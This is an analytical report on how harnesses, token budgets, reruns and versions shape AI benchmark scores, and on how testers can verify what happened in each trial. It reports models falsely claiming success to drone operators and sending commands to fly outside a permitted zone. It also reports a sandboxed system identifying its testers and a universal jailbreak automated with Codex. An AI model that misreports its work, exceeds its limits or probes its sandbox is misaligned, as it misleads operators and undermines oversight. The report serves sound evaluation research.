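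With all ten models included, the variance between the models' averages is 4.7 times the variance between the harnesses' averages, which looks similar to what Shi and colleagues found. This ratio depends heavily on two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which score far below the others. Leaving them out, without rerunning any trials or changing any harnesses, lowers the ratio to 1.1, meaning that models and harnesses matter about equally among the remaining eight.

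Strong models therefore differ less from one another, which makes the harness relatively more important. But their scores seem to depend less on the harness in absolute terms. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would mean a perfect inverse order). The correlation was still −0.67 when they left out Qwen3.8-27B.

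The tendency for stronger models to vary less across harnesses does not hold for every measure or test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and fairly steady scores, yet the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points across harnesses. Shi and colleagues also built a set of 82 very hard tasks, on which the best three models gained most from their providers' own harnesses. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Most of the weaker models solved fewer than 10% in either harness, which left them little room to vary. This is only modest evidence against the pattern, because each combination of model and harness had one attempt per task and the gap for GPT-5.5 is seven tasks.

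Results on these 82 tasks also show that comparing one model in its provider's harness with another in a shared harness can mislead, even when the models' ranking is the same with either type of harness. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 when both used Terminus-2 and when each used its own provider's harness. But Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 20.7%, slightly more than GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2, so a leaderboard with only those two entries would have wrongly ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first.

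### A swap compared with a rerun

Some reported harness effects are probably due to chance. Liu and Han point out that most earlier comparisons ran each combination once, although ten runs of a single unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. They therefore reran unchanged systems to get a baseline, measuring the share of tasks that switched between success and failure.

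On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Liu and Han used the two Qwen models to test whether each harness reliably solved particular tasks that another harness did not. When they compared pairs of harnesses on the same task over two runs, they found 12 cases where exactly one of the two harnesses solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, about what chance would give.

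Four of the seven models also attempted 445 easier tasks, enough to put useful limits on the differences between harnesses. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on a single model, the 90% interval for the difference was entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

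A single run can suggest a harness effect that disappears when runs are combined. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs combined, the difference was not significant.

Too few tasks cause the same problem as too few runs. With 45 tasks and one run on each side, Liu and Han calculate that a tester would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a tester would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. If repeat runs in Harness-Bench vary about as much as Liu and Han's did, chance alone would put the best and worst of seven identical harnesses roughly 3 or 4 points apart. The 5-point gaps among Harness-Bench's stronger models are therefore not much larger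 than chance would produce, but the 39-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B clearly is.

By the same standard, the repeats in the position paper agree surprisingly well. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task in 100. Ordinary run-to-run variation is probably larger than the 1% share in that study suggests, but it would have to be several times larger to explain a gain of 13 points.

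Poor installation can also produce false harness effects. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses on one model in which scores spanned 27.4 points. In that study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A national body testing an unfamiliar product could likewise record its own setup error as a weakness of the product.

### Why a better harness sometimes helps a lot

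On the larger set of tasks in Liu and Han's data, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, a gap that luck does not fully explain. Based on the logs, a possible cause is how OpenCode handled long responses. Each harness limits the length of a single response from the model. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

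In cases like this, the harness determines whether the model gets to finish, and MedicalHarness provides broader evidence of this. It measured how often each system gave a scorable answer to clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories. For the same model, that rate differed by as much as 54 points across harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. One harness, ZeroClaw, hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation trials with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its low score there is weak evidence of whether the model could do the calculations.

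The effect also depends on the type of task. For questions about long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% with the interaction included. These histories are too long for the model's context, so the harness has to help the model find the right passage. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of the questions correctly in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. For workflows across many clinical files, almost every system failed almost every task, and repeats accounted for 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model did.

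Wang and colleagues built a simple harness and switched off one feature at a time to isolate each feature's effect. Condensing the history mattered most for long tasks in a web browser. Without it, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 44% to 5%, and the history outgrew its limit in 67 of 72 trials. The researchers had set that limit low to make condensing necessary. At the models' normal limits, the commercial harnesses condensed the history in only 2% to 5% of trials, so condensing cannot explain most of the ordinary differences between harnesses.

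The way a harness presents its tools can also change the result. When the experimental harness hid its tools behind a search function, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found a tool and then called it in a way the harness rejected in 95 of 96 calculation trials. The model still succeeded as often as before, but it used three times as many tokens. The same change lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks by up to 15 points.

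Removing a tool may barely change a model's result if the model has another way to do the same work. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard repairs. The second result is more surprising, because a program can edit files through a command line but can run very little without one. More tools don't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite the company Vercel, whose system rose from 80% to 100% on its tasks after Vercel cut the system's tools from 15 to 2.

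### Tokens or points

Harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard repairs, Liu and Han spent three to four times as much per trial in Claude Code as in OpenCode. The extra spending produced no detectable gain, with 41 successes in 90 trials against 36. With other models, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses were within 10% of each other in cost. The harness that sends the fewest tokens per step is not always the cheapest, because the model may take more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

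Harness-Bench has similar cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a harness called Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

This difference in cost probably explains part of the conflict over scores. Zhang and colleagues stopped every trial at 50 steps, and in their logs, runs with the minimal harness often reached a plausible repair but hit the limit before finishing it. Liu and Han let trials run much longer, so a wasteful harness could take its extra steps and still succeed. Waste therefore lowers the score when the limit is tight and raises the cost when it is generous. A body that wants to compare harnesses has to report cost alongside score, and should preferably test at more than one limit.

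### Small on average, large for one model

An average over models can hide a large effect on one of them. Huyut (2026) tested this in *The Harness Is the Model*, using a simulated bank where a system must follow 11 families of rules, such as a 14-day limit on withdrawing from a credit agreement. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases once under each of five harnesses. One harness looked up the customer's details in advance and asked the model for a single decision. Another let the model call tools step by step, with the bank's manual in its prompt. The other three each changed one thing about the second setup. In the first of these, the model had to search for the manual's rules. In the next, it received a long customer history. In the last, another copy of the same model reviewed its actions and could block them.

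A case counted as correct if the system neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the harness. For qwen3.8-flash-next, it ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, and that model ranked last of the four when it had to search for the rules and first when it had a reviewer. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, it ranged from 87.8% to 89.7%, a difference no larger than chance would produce.

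The harness's effect on qwen3.8-flash-next is well supported (p < 0.001), though this model had the largest spread of the four, and luck has probably inflated it somewhat. Evidence that harnesses affect the four models differently is weaker. Huyut's test of the interaction gives p = 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Some failures persisted in every harness. The models often miscounted days, and the reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit, presumably because it made the same mistake.

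Gringras (2026) studied safety more broadly in *Safety Under Scaffolding* ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Six models answered questions from tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The models answered both directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of test explained 15.1%.

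Two of the harnesses lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the replies. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, so averaging the two models would hide most of the effect.

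The figure of 0.5% makes the effect sound smaller than it is. If 70% of answers are safe, the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Effects of 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points have a variance of about 0.0009, which is 0.4% of that. A harness that turns 7 answers in every 100 from safe to unsafe can therefore explain less than 1% of the variation in single answers. MedicalHarness reports shares of the variation in averages over many tasks, where most of this question-by-question variation has cancelled out, so its 12% for the harness is not on the same scale as Gringras's 0.5%.

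It is also unclear whether map-reduce made the models less safe or changed the test. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the parts. Gringras separately compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions and found that the format alone changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats must be scored differently. A bank or hospital whose product splits up users' questions would still want to know about the lower score, but a tester cannot assume that a lower score in a new harness means worse intentions or weaker safety training. Gringras also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software, and calls for an independent team to repeat the study with a different model in that role.

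If a harness reliably suits one model, choosing a harness for each model should improve results on new tasks. Yao and colleagues tested this by choosing the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then comparing those choices with a single harness for all the models on another set. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. Some of the match between model and harness is therefore real, but much of the apparent match in average scores on one set of tasks disappears on another.

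### Does a wider test only add noise?

Anka Reuel's complaint that wider tests add sources of variation is a serious objection to this part of the proposal. She also told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well. If a score for the model alone is already unreliable, a score that also depends on the harness, the tools and the budget might be even less reliable.

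In MedicalHarness, the harness and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation. For tasks that involve acting, a tester cannot avoid the harness's effect by testing the model alone, because some harness has to run the model's commands. If a tester picks one harness and publishes the score under the model's name, that harness still affects the score, but the test does not measure how much.

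The bank study shows how misleading a result can be when the tested setup differs from the deployed one. Suppose a tester runs qwen3.8-flash-next with a reviewer and gets 93.6% on 156 cases, with a standard error of about 2 points. The bank then deploys the model with a search function instead, where the measured rate is 82.1%. The test result is more than 11 points too high, and repeating the test would shrink the standard error without closing that gap. Testing the bank's actual system on 156 cases would have been much more useful, even with a standard error of about 3 points, because it would have avoided the gap.

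The extra variance also depends on the question. If an agency wants to know whether it can rely on one product, the harness is part of that product and does not vary, so the agency needs only repeated trials and enough tasks. Variation between harnesses matters when the claim is about a model in whatever harness people may use. The harnesses tested are then a sample, like the tasks in the earlier calculation, and more runs in the same harness do not reduce the variance between harnesses.

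The number of harnesses a tester needs depends on the model. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the seven harnesses, while Qwen3.8-27B's had one of about 15. A tester who picked one harness at random would typically be off by that much in estimating each model's average, and using four harnesses would halve the error. A quick trial in two very different harnesses would probably be enough to show whether a model's scores depend heavily on the harness.

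Measuring the effect of the harness can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on a grid of 1,800 trials, while the experiment by Shi and colleagues cost more than $300,000. Zhang and colleagues require at least two models and two harnesses, with everything else held constant, and want every published score to include a standard description of the harness. Liu and Han's results suggest rerunning every combination at least once. A testing body could run such a grid before claiming that one model is better than another, and withhold the ranking if it reverses.

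Reuel's objection applies more strongly to groups of systems that work together. If five models can each run in five harnesses, there are 25 systems and 300 pairs of different systems. No testing body could run them all several times, so it would have to test the combinations that people use and make no claims about the rest.

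## Should every model be tested under the same conditions?

Testers need identical conditions to tell which of two models is better, but those conditions can understate what either can do, because a shared harness suits some models more than others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Letting each provider supply its own best harness avoids this problem, but the scores then compare whole systems, and a reader cannot tell how much of a lead comes from the model.

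Zhang and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its provider's own. The change of harness raised its score by 9.5 percentage points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

### One model in two harnesses

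ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

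OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from step to step. The other, compaction, replaces older history with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since found an even larger effect. Its finding is useful because a company deserves some suspicion when it publishes a better score for its own product in its own setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses on games outside the public set. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

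| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

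The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, so the difference between them is not due only to the harness. The harness changes the score by 36 points at the max setting and by about 80 at the low setting. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

These gaps are many times larger than the few points that separate most coding harnesses when the model is strong. One likely reason is that a coding system that loses track of a repair can reread the program's files. In a game without instructions, much of what a model has worked out exists only in its reasoning, which the Standard harness discards unless the model writes it down.

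ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to show how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with the harness used.

Readers go wrong when they compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reported a score of 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage. When both models are tested in the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points rather than 92.

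Astra's lead over other companies' models may depend on the harness too. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, but Strands Agents claims it scored 99.95% with the open-source harness that Strands makes. That score has not been confirmed, and the harness may contain hints about the games if its makers studied them. If the claim is correct, the test can't distinguish Astra from Opus 5 when each has a harness that suits it.

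### Which claim does the test have to support?

OpenAI's playbook deals with the conflict by describing three kinds of claim a tester might want to make and the harness that each one needs.

When a tester wants to show that a system can do a certain kind of work, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have, and a report that explains why the setup is realistic. Leaving out a useful feature can produce a false negative. For instance, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated network attacks when the harness uses compaction. OpenAI got this result on its own test, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores make it easy to believe. Success in such a setup is good evidence of ability, but failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a better harness might have changed the outcome.

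For claims that one system outperforms another, OpenAI accepts either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses that the tester picks in advance. Zhang and colleagues similarly accept a single locked harness or a grid that runs every model in several harnesses, but they point out that a locked harness gives a ranking only for that harness. Comparing models that each run in their own optimised harness is also legitimate, but OpenAI wants reports to label it as a comparison of systems.

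Testing claims about safeguards requires the kind of harness a determined attacker would build. UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build software that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place over many turns. A tester who only typed in forbidden questions would have learned much less about the danger. But OpenAI adds that too generous a budget can make an attack look likelier or more severe than it would be in practice.

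The claim also determines which version of the model to test. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, British and American government testers each received one checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. The American testers used the first for part of their work and switched to the second when the first refused. Results from the less restricted checkpoint show what the model can do but overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

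OpenAI's models are among those tested, and some of its advice would favour its products. It suggests Codex CLI, its open-source coding harness, as a shared setup for comparing coding systems. No other company's model ran in Codex in the study by Shi and colleagues, so it is unclear whether Codex would be fair to rivals. OpenAI also recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use the settings in its own products.

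Companies have much more reason to investigate a score that looks too low than one that looks too high, so their corrections will tend to raise their results. A national body can safely accept a provider's harness when it wants to know what a system can do, since the main risk is missing an ability. To compare systems, it should choose the harnesses itself before seeing any scores.

### How large a budget?

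Token budgets create a similar conflict, because an equal cap for every model may hide more of what the stronger ones can do. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped every model at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions.

OpenAI's playbook reports that raising the budget on UK AISI's cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the limit. Not every model keeps improving, however. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted five models' results on "The Last Ones" against tokens used. They counted a curve as flat if, near the limit, it rose by less than 1 percentage point for every tenfold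 increase in tokens.

Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had also levelled off, with a high average that was still below the full 32 steps. The AI Security Institute had found the earlier checkpoint still improving at 100 million tokens, so a token budget that is too small for one version of a model can be enough for the next.

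Outside cyber security, a larger budget sometimes makes almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, also ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other tests, using the same harness, with compaction, for every model. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the top of the range that published tests typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
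|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

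The gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. More surprisingly, even a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing on HealthBench. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a system can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

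Some of the gains also depend on how the researchers handled answers. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a trial, and the trial counted as a success if any was right. In half the trials, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it.

An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so this feedback is realistic in a cyber test. Someone asking a difficult factual question has no answer key, so the result without feedback is a better guide to that use. Even that result may be too high, since success rates fell on most of the tests when the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer.

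A fixed token budget can also distort how fast models appear to improve. UK AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

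UK AISI nevertheless keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the cap keeps results comparable, and that without it success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate appears to be an extrapolation. Keeping the old cap for the trend and also reporting results with a larger budget is a sensible compromise, as long as readers don't take the capped figure as the limit of what a model can do.

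UK AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" as a way to choose the larger budget. Testers would raise a model's token budget until extra tokens no longer helped it reach harder tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes another guide, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for a business, but it may be too small for a test of dangerous abilities, because a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay more for each success.

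### When the tester changes the test

Testers sometimes have to change their own conditions. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which UK AISI develops. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it also ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. The table shows the estimated length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time.

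| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The Inspect estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an interval from 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, METR ran three models in both Vivaria and Inspect, and each model's results were nearly identical in the two.

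METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and ordinary random variation. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Progress also looked faster with the better set of tasks, as the estimated time for the frontier time horizon to double, counting from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. To compare models over many years, a national body would need agreements with providers to keep old models accessible. It would also need to label its results by version, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does.

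Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR used a slightly modified version of its shared harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Such a change does little harm when the tester declares it, and it may prevent a model from failing for trivial reasons.

Results can also change without any new trials. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The method of analysis is therefore one of the test conditions. A testing body that keeps its raw results can recalculate every model's score when the method changes.

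### What to fix and what to declare

For a comparison, a testing body can fix these conditions:

- The tasks, including their exact wording.
- The scoring, including the number of trials and the rule for combining them. OpenAI's safety report counts a simulated network attack as a pass if any of 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of UK AISI's 10 attempts, and a system with a true success rate of 10% would earn a pass under OpenAI's rule more than 80% of the time.
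- The starting state, including network access. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because, with the web available, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub.
- The budget, in a stated unit. Equal numbers of tokens can cost different amounts, because providers charge different prices, and a limit in minutes depends on how fast a provider's servers respond.
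- The model version. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint never completed the Cooling Tower simulation, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI.

Other conditions may vary between models if the report declares them. These include the harness, the tools, compaction, the feedback a system receives and the reasoning setting. Requiring the same reasoning setting for every model can be meaningless, because one provider's "high" may not match another's. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and gave all of them the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

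A declaration has to include version numbers. Liu and Han report that popular harnesses get more than two updates a day, so "tested in Claude Code" does not identify which version was used. Safeguards may also vary, as long as testers count refusals separately in the report.

### A test with 2,000 trials

Suppose a national body wants to compare several models and also learn how much each one can do. It runs each model on 100 tasks, in both a common harness and the provider's own, with a small and a large budget, and repeats each combination five times. That makes 100 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 trials per model, which would cost $10,000 at an average of $5 per trial, or $600,000 at $300 per trial.

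Both prices are assumptions, and published costs are much closer to the lower one. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's cyber trials cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with the institute, paid under $1 per trial for easier tasks, up to $20 for most others, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. At UK AISI's average, the design would cost about $20,000 per model.

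A price of $300 is three times the highest of these figures, but very long tasks could reach it. UK AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program. That is 20 times the institute's own limit, so even at its average cost such a trial would cost $200. Expensive models also raise costs, and the twelve ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra cost about $359,000 in total. None of these figures seems to include staff time or writing good tasks.

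The body may be able to save money by getting the results for both budgets from the same trials. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens a system has used when it first succeeds. If it succeeds after 8 million tokens, the trial counts as a failure at a budget of 5 million and a success at 10 million. One long trial gives a result for every smaller budget, which would cut the design to 1,000 trials. This would save less than half the cost, because the small-budget trials it removes are the cheaper ones. The method also assumes that the system would have worked in the same way with a smaller budget, so it is unreliable if the harness shows the model how much budget remains. A few separate trials at the small budget would test that assumption.

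Results from the common harness can be used to compare models, and those from the providers' harnesses to compare systems. For the claim about ability, the body would report each model's score with its best combination of harness and budget. The best of four scores is probably a little too high, because luck helps determine which is highest. Rerunning the best combination would correct for this.

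If the within-task variance is 0.10, as in the earlier example, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of 2 points on these 100 tasks. The design could therefore easily detect an effect as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3, but it would often miss a difference of 3 or 4 points.

### Where to spend extra trials

Running every task five times in each combination wastes money on tasks that always succeed or always fail. A pilot can identify most of these tasks. Suppose the body first runs each task twice in each of the four combinations, which takes 800 trials and gives eight results per task. Fifty tasks succeed every time, 10 fail every time, and 40 give mixed results.

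The body then uses the remaining 1,200 trials on the 40 mixed tasks, so each gets an average of 9.5 trials per combination instead of five. If about half the trials on each of these tasks succeed, the standard error of each combination's score on the 100 tasks falls from 1.4 points to 1.0. The body would need 3,800 trials in total to achieve that with the same number of trials on every task.

The extra trials can distort the score if the tester just counts successes across all trials. In this example, the true average success rate over the 100 tasks is 70%. But most of the trials now come from the mixed tasks, so only 1,160 of the 2,000 trials (58%) succeed. To avoid this, the tester has to calculate a success rate for each task and then average those rates.

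Even with averaging by task, the design has a subtler bias against rare results. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a task in every combination, it will fail all eight pilot trials 43% of the time. The task then gets no further trials, and the tester records it as impossible. Over many such tasks, the design would report an average success rate of about 6.6% instead of 10%. Similarly, a 90% success rate would appear as about 93%. These errors make dangerous abilities look rarer and useful systems look more reliable than they are.

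The body could estimate what it has missed by rerunning a random sample of the tasks that looked settled. It could also use the pilot only to decide how to allocate the later trials, run at least one later trial of every task in each combination, and calculate the scores from the later trials alone. This second method removes the bias but leaves the 800 pilot results out of the scores.

For a test of dangerous abilities, the extra trials should probably go to the tasks the model failed all eight times, because a single success could change the conclusion. In either case, the body should set the rule for extra trials before the pilot begins, since a tester who can add trials after seeing the scores may keep going until the expected model is ahead.

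## How can the tester know what happened in each trial?

A tester can usually work out what happened in a trial by comparing several records of it, as long as at least one is outside the control of the system and its provider. The system's closing message is weak evidence. In the drone experiments by Ramos Silva and Burke, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator.

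A score that the tester calculates from the final state is better evidence, but it shows only how the trial ended. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers ordered the model to fly the drone far outside a permitted zone. The drone stayed inside the zone every time, so all 110 trials passed. The logs show that the model refused the order in 48 trials. In the other 62, it sent the command, and the server between the model and the drone blocked it. Anyone planning to use these models without such a server would need to know how often they sent the command.

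### What each record can show

A trial of a tool-using system can leave five kinds of record.

| Record | Who controls it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The provider generates them, and the tester can save whatever it receives | What the system claimed, what it refused and sometimes its reasons |
| Tool calls and their results | Whoever runs the harness | What the system asked for and what it got back |
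| State of the environment, such as files and databases | The tester, if it hosts the sandbox | What changed, and whether the system did the work |
| Network traffic | The tester, if it records from outside the sandbox | Which outside computers the system contacted and how much data it sent |
| Provider-side logs | The provider | The exact model version, any safeguards that acted, and reasoning that the provider does not release |

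Testers call the saved sequence of outputs, tool calls and results a transcript, and it can leave out a lot of what happened. Suppose the system in the invoice trial runs a script that it describes as a test, and the script downloads a repaired copy of the program from a website. The transcript may show only a test run. The network log shows the download, and the file record shows the due-date file changing a moment later.

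Comparing two records of the same events also exposes gaps in either one. In the core drone trials on one type of autopilot, the harness counted 14,769 tool calls from the models and the server logged 14,765. The four missing calls named tools that did not exist, so the harness had rejected them before they reached the server. Ramos Silva and Burke found a much larger gap in the costs of models they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its meter read 40% too low compared with their own record of each trial's cost.

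The tester also has to keep its records out of the system's reach. UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI system, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A system that can find that much could probably find a log kept in the same place, and might alter it.

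### Who says the drone arrived?

Ramos Silva and Burke, at the University of California, Irvine, used recorded data, never the model's account, to determine what the drone had done on each flight. A recorder repeatedly read the drone's position, altitude and other data but could not send it commands. The server kept a log that allowed new entries but no changes to old ones. When a reading needed confirmation, the researchers checked it against a capture of the messages exchanged with the drone. A program compared this evidence with each mission's requirements. The researchers stored the model's closing report separately, which allowed them to count its false claims.

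In the main part of the study, eleven model setups attempted eight missions five times each on two types of autopilot software, which makes 880 trials. The researchers scored 863 of them. Their own infrastructure had spoiled ten of the 17 they left out. Smaller sets of trials, including 27 with real drones, brought the total to 1,037.

Some of the 123 failures also came from the researchers' own instruments. In 16 trials, their mission software accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but never flew it. In 10 of those, the model repeated the software's false report of completion as its own. In another 20 trials, models received a message that the drone had accepted a movement command and assumed that it had arrived. They reported success every time, although the tool's description included an instruction to check. Altogether, 30 of the 62 false claims repeated a success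 message generated by the server, while the other 32 were the models' own.

The recorder was independent of the models, but it does not seem to have been fully independent of the server. The recorder's requests, which the server logged alongside the models' calls, made up 45% of all calls in the core trials on one autopilot. A server fault could therefore have given both the model and the recorder false readings. The autopilot's own log does not have this weakness. When the researchers deliberately killed the controlling program in mid-flight, the recorder stopped too, but the server's log and the autopilot's log covered the period it missed.

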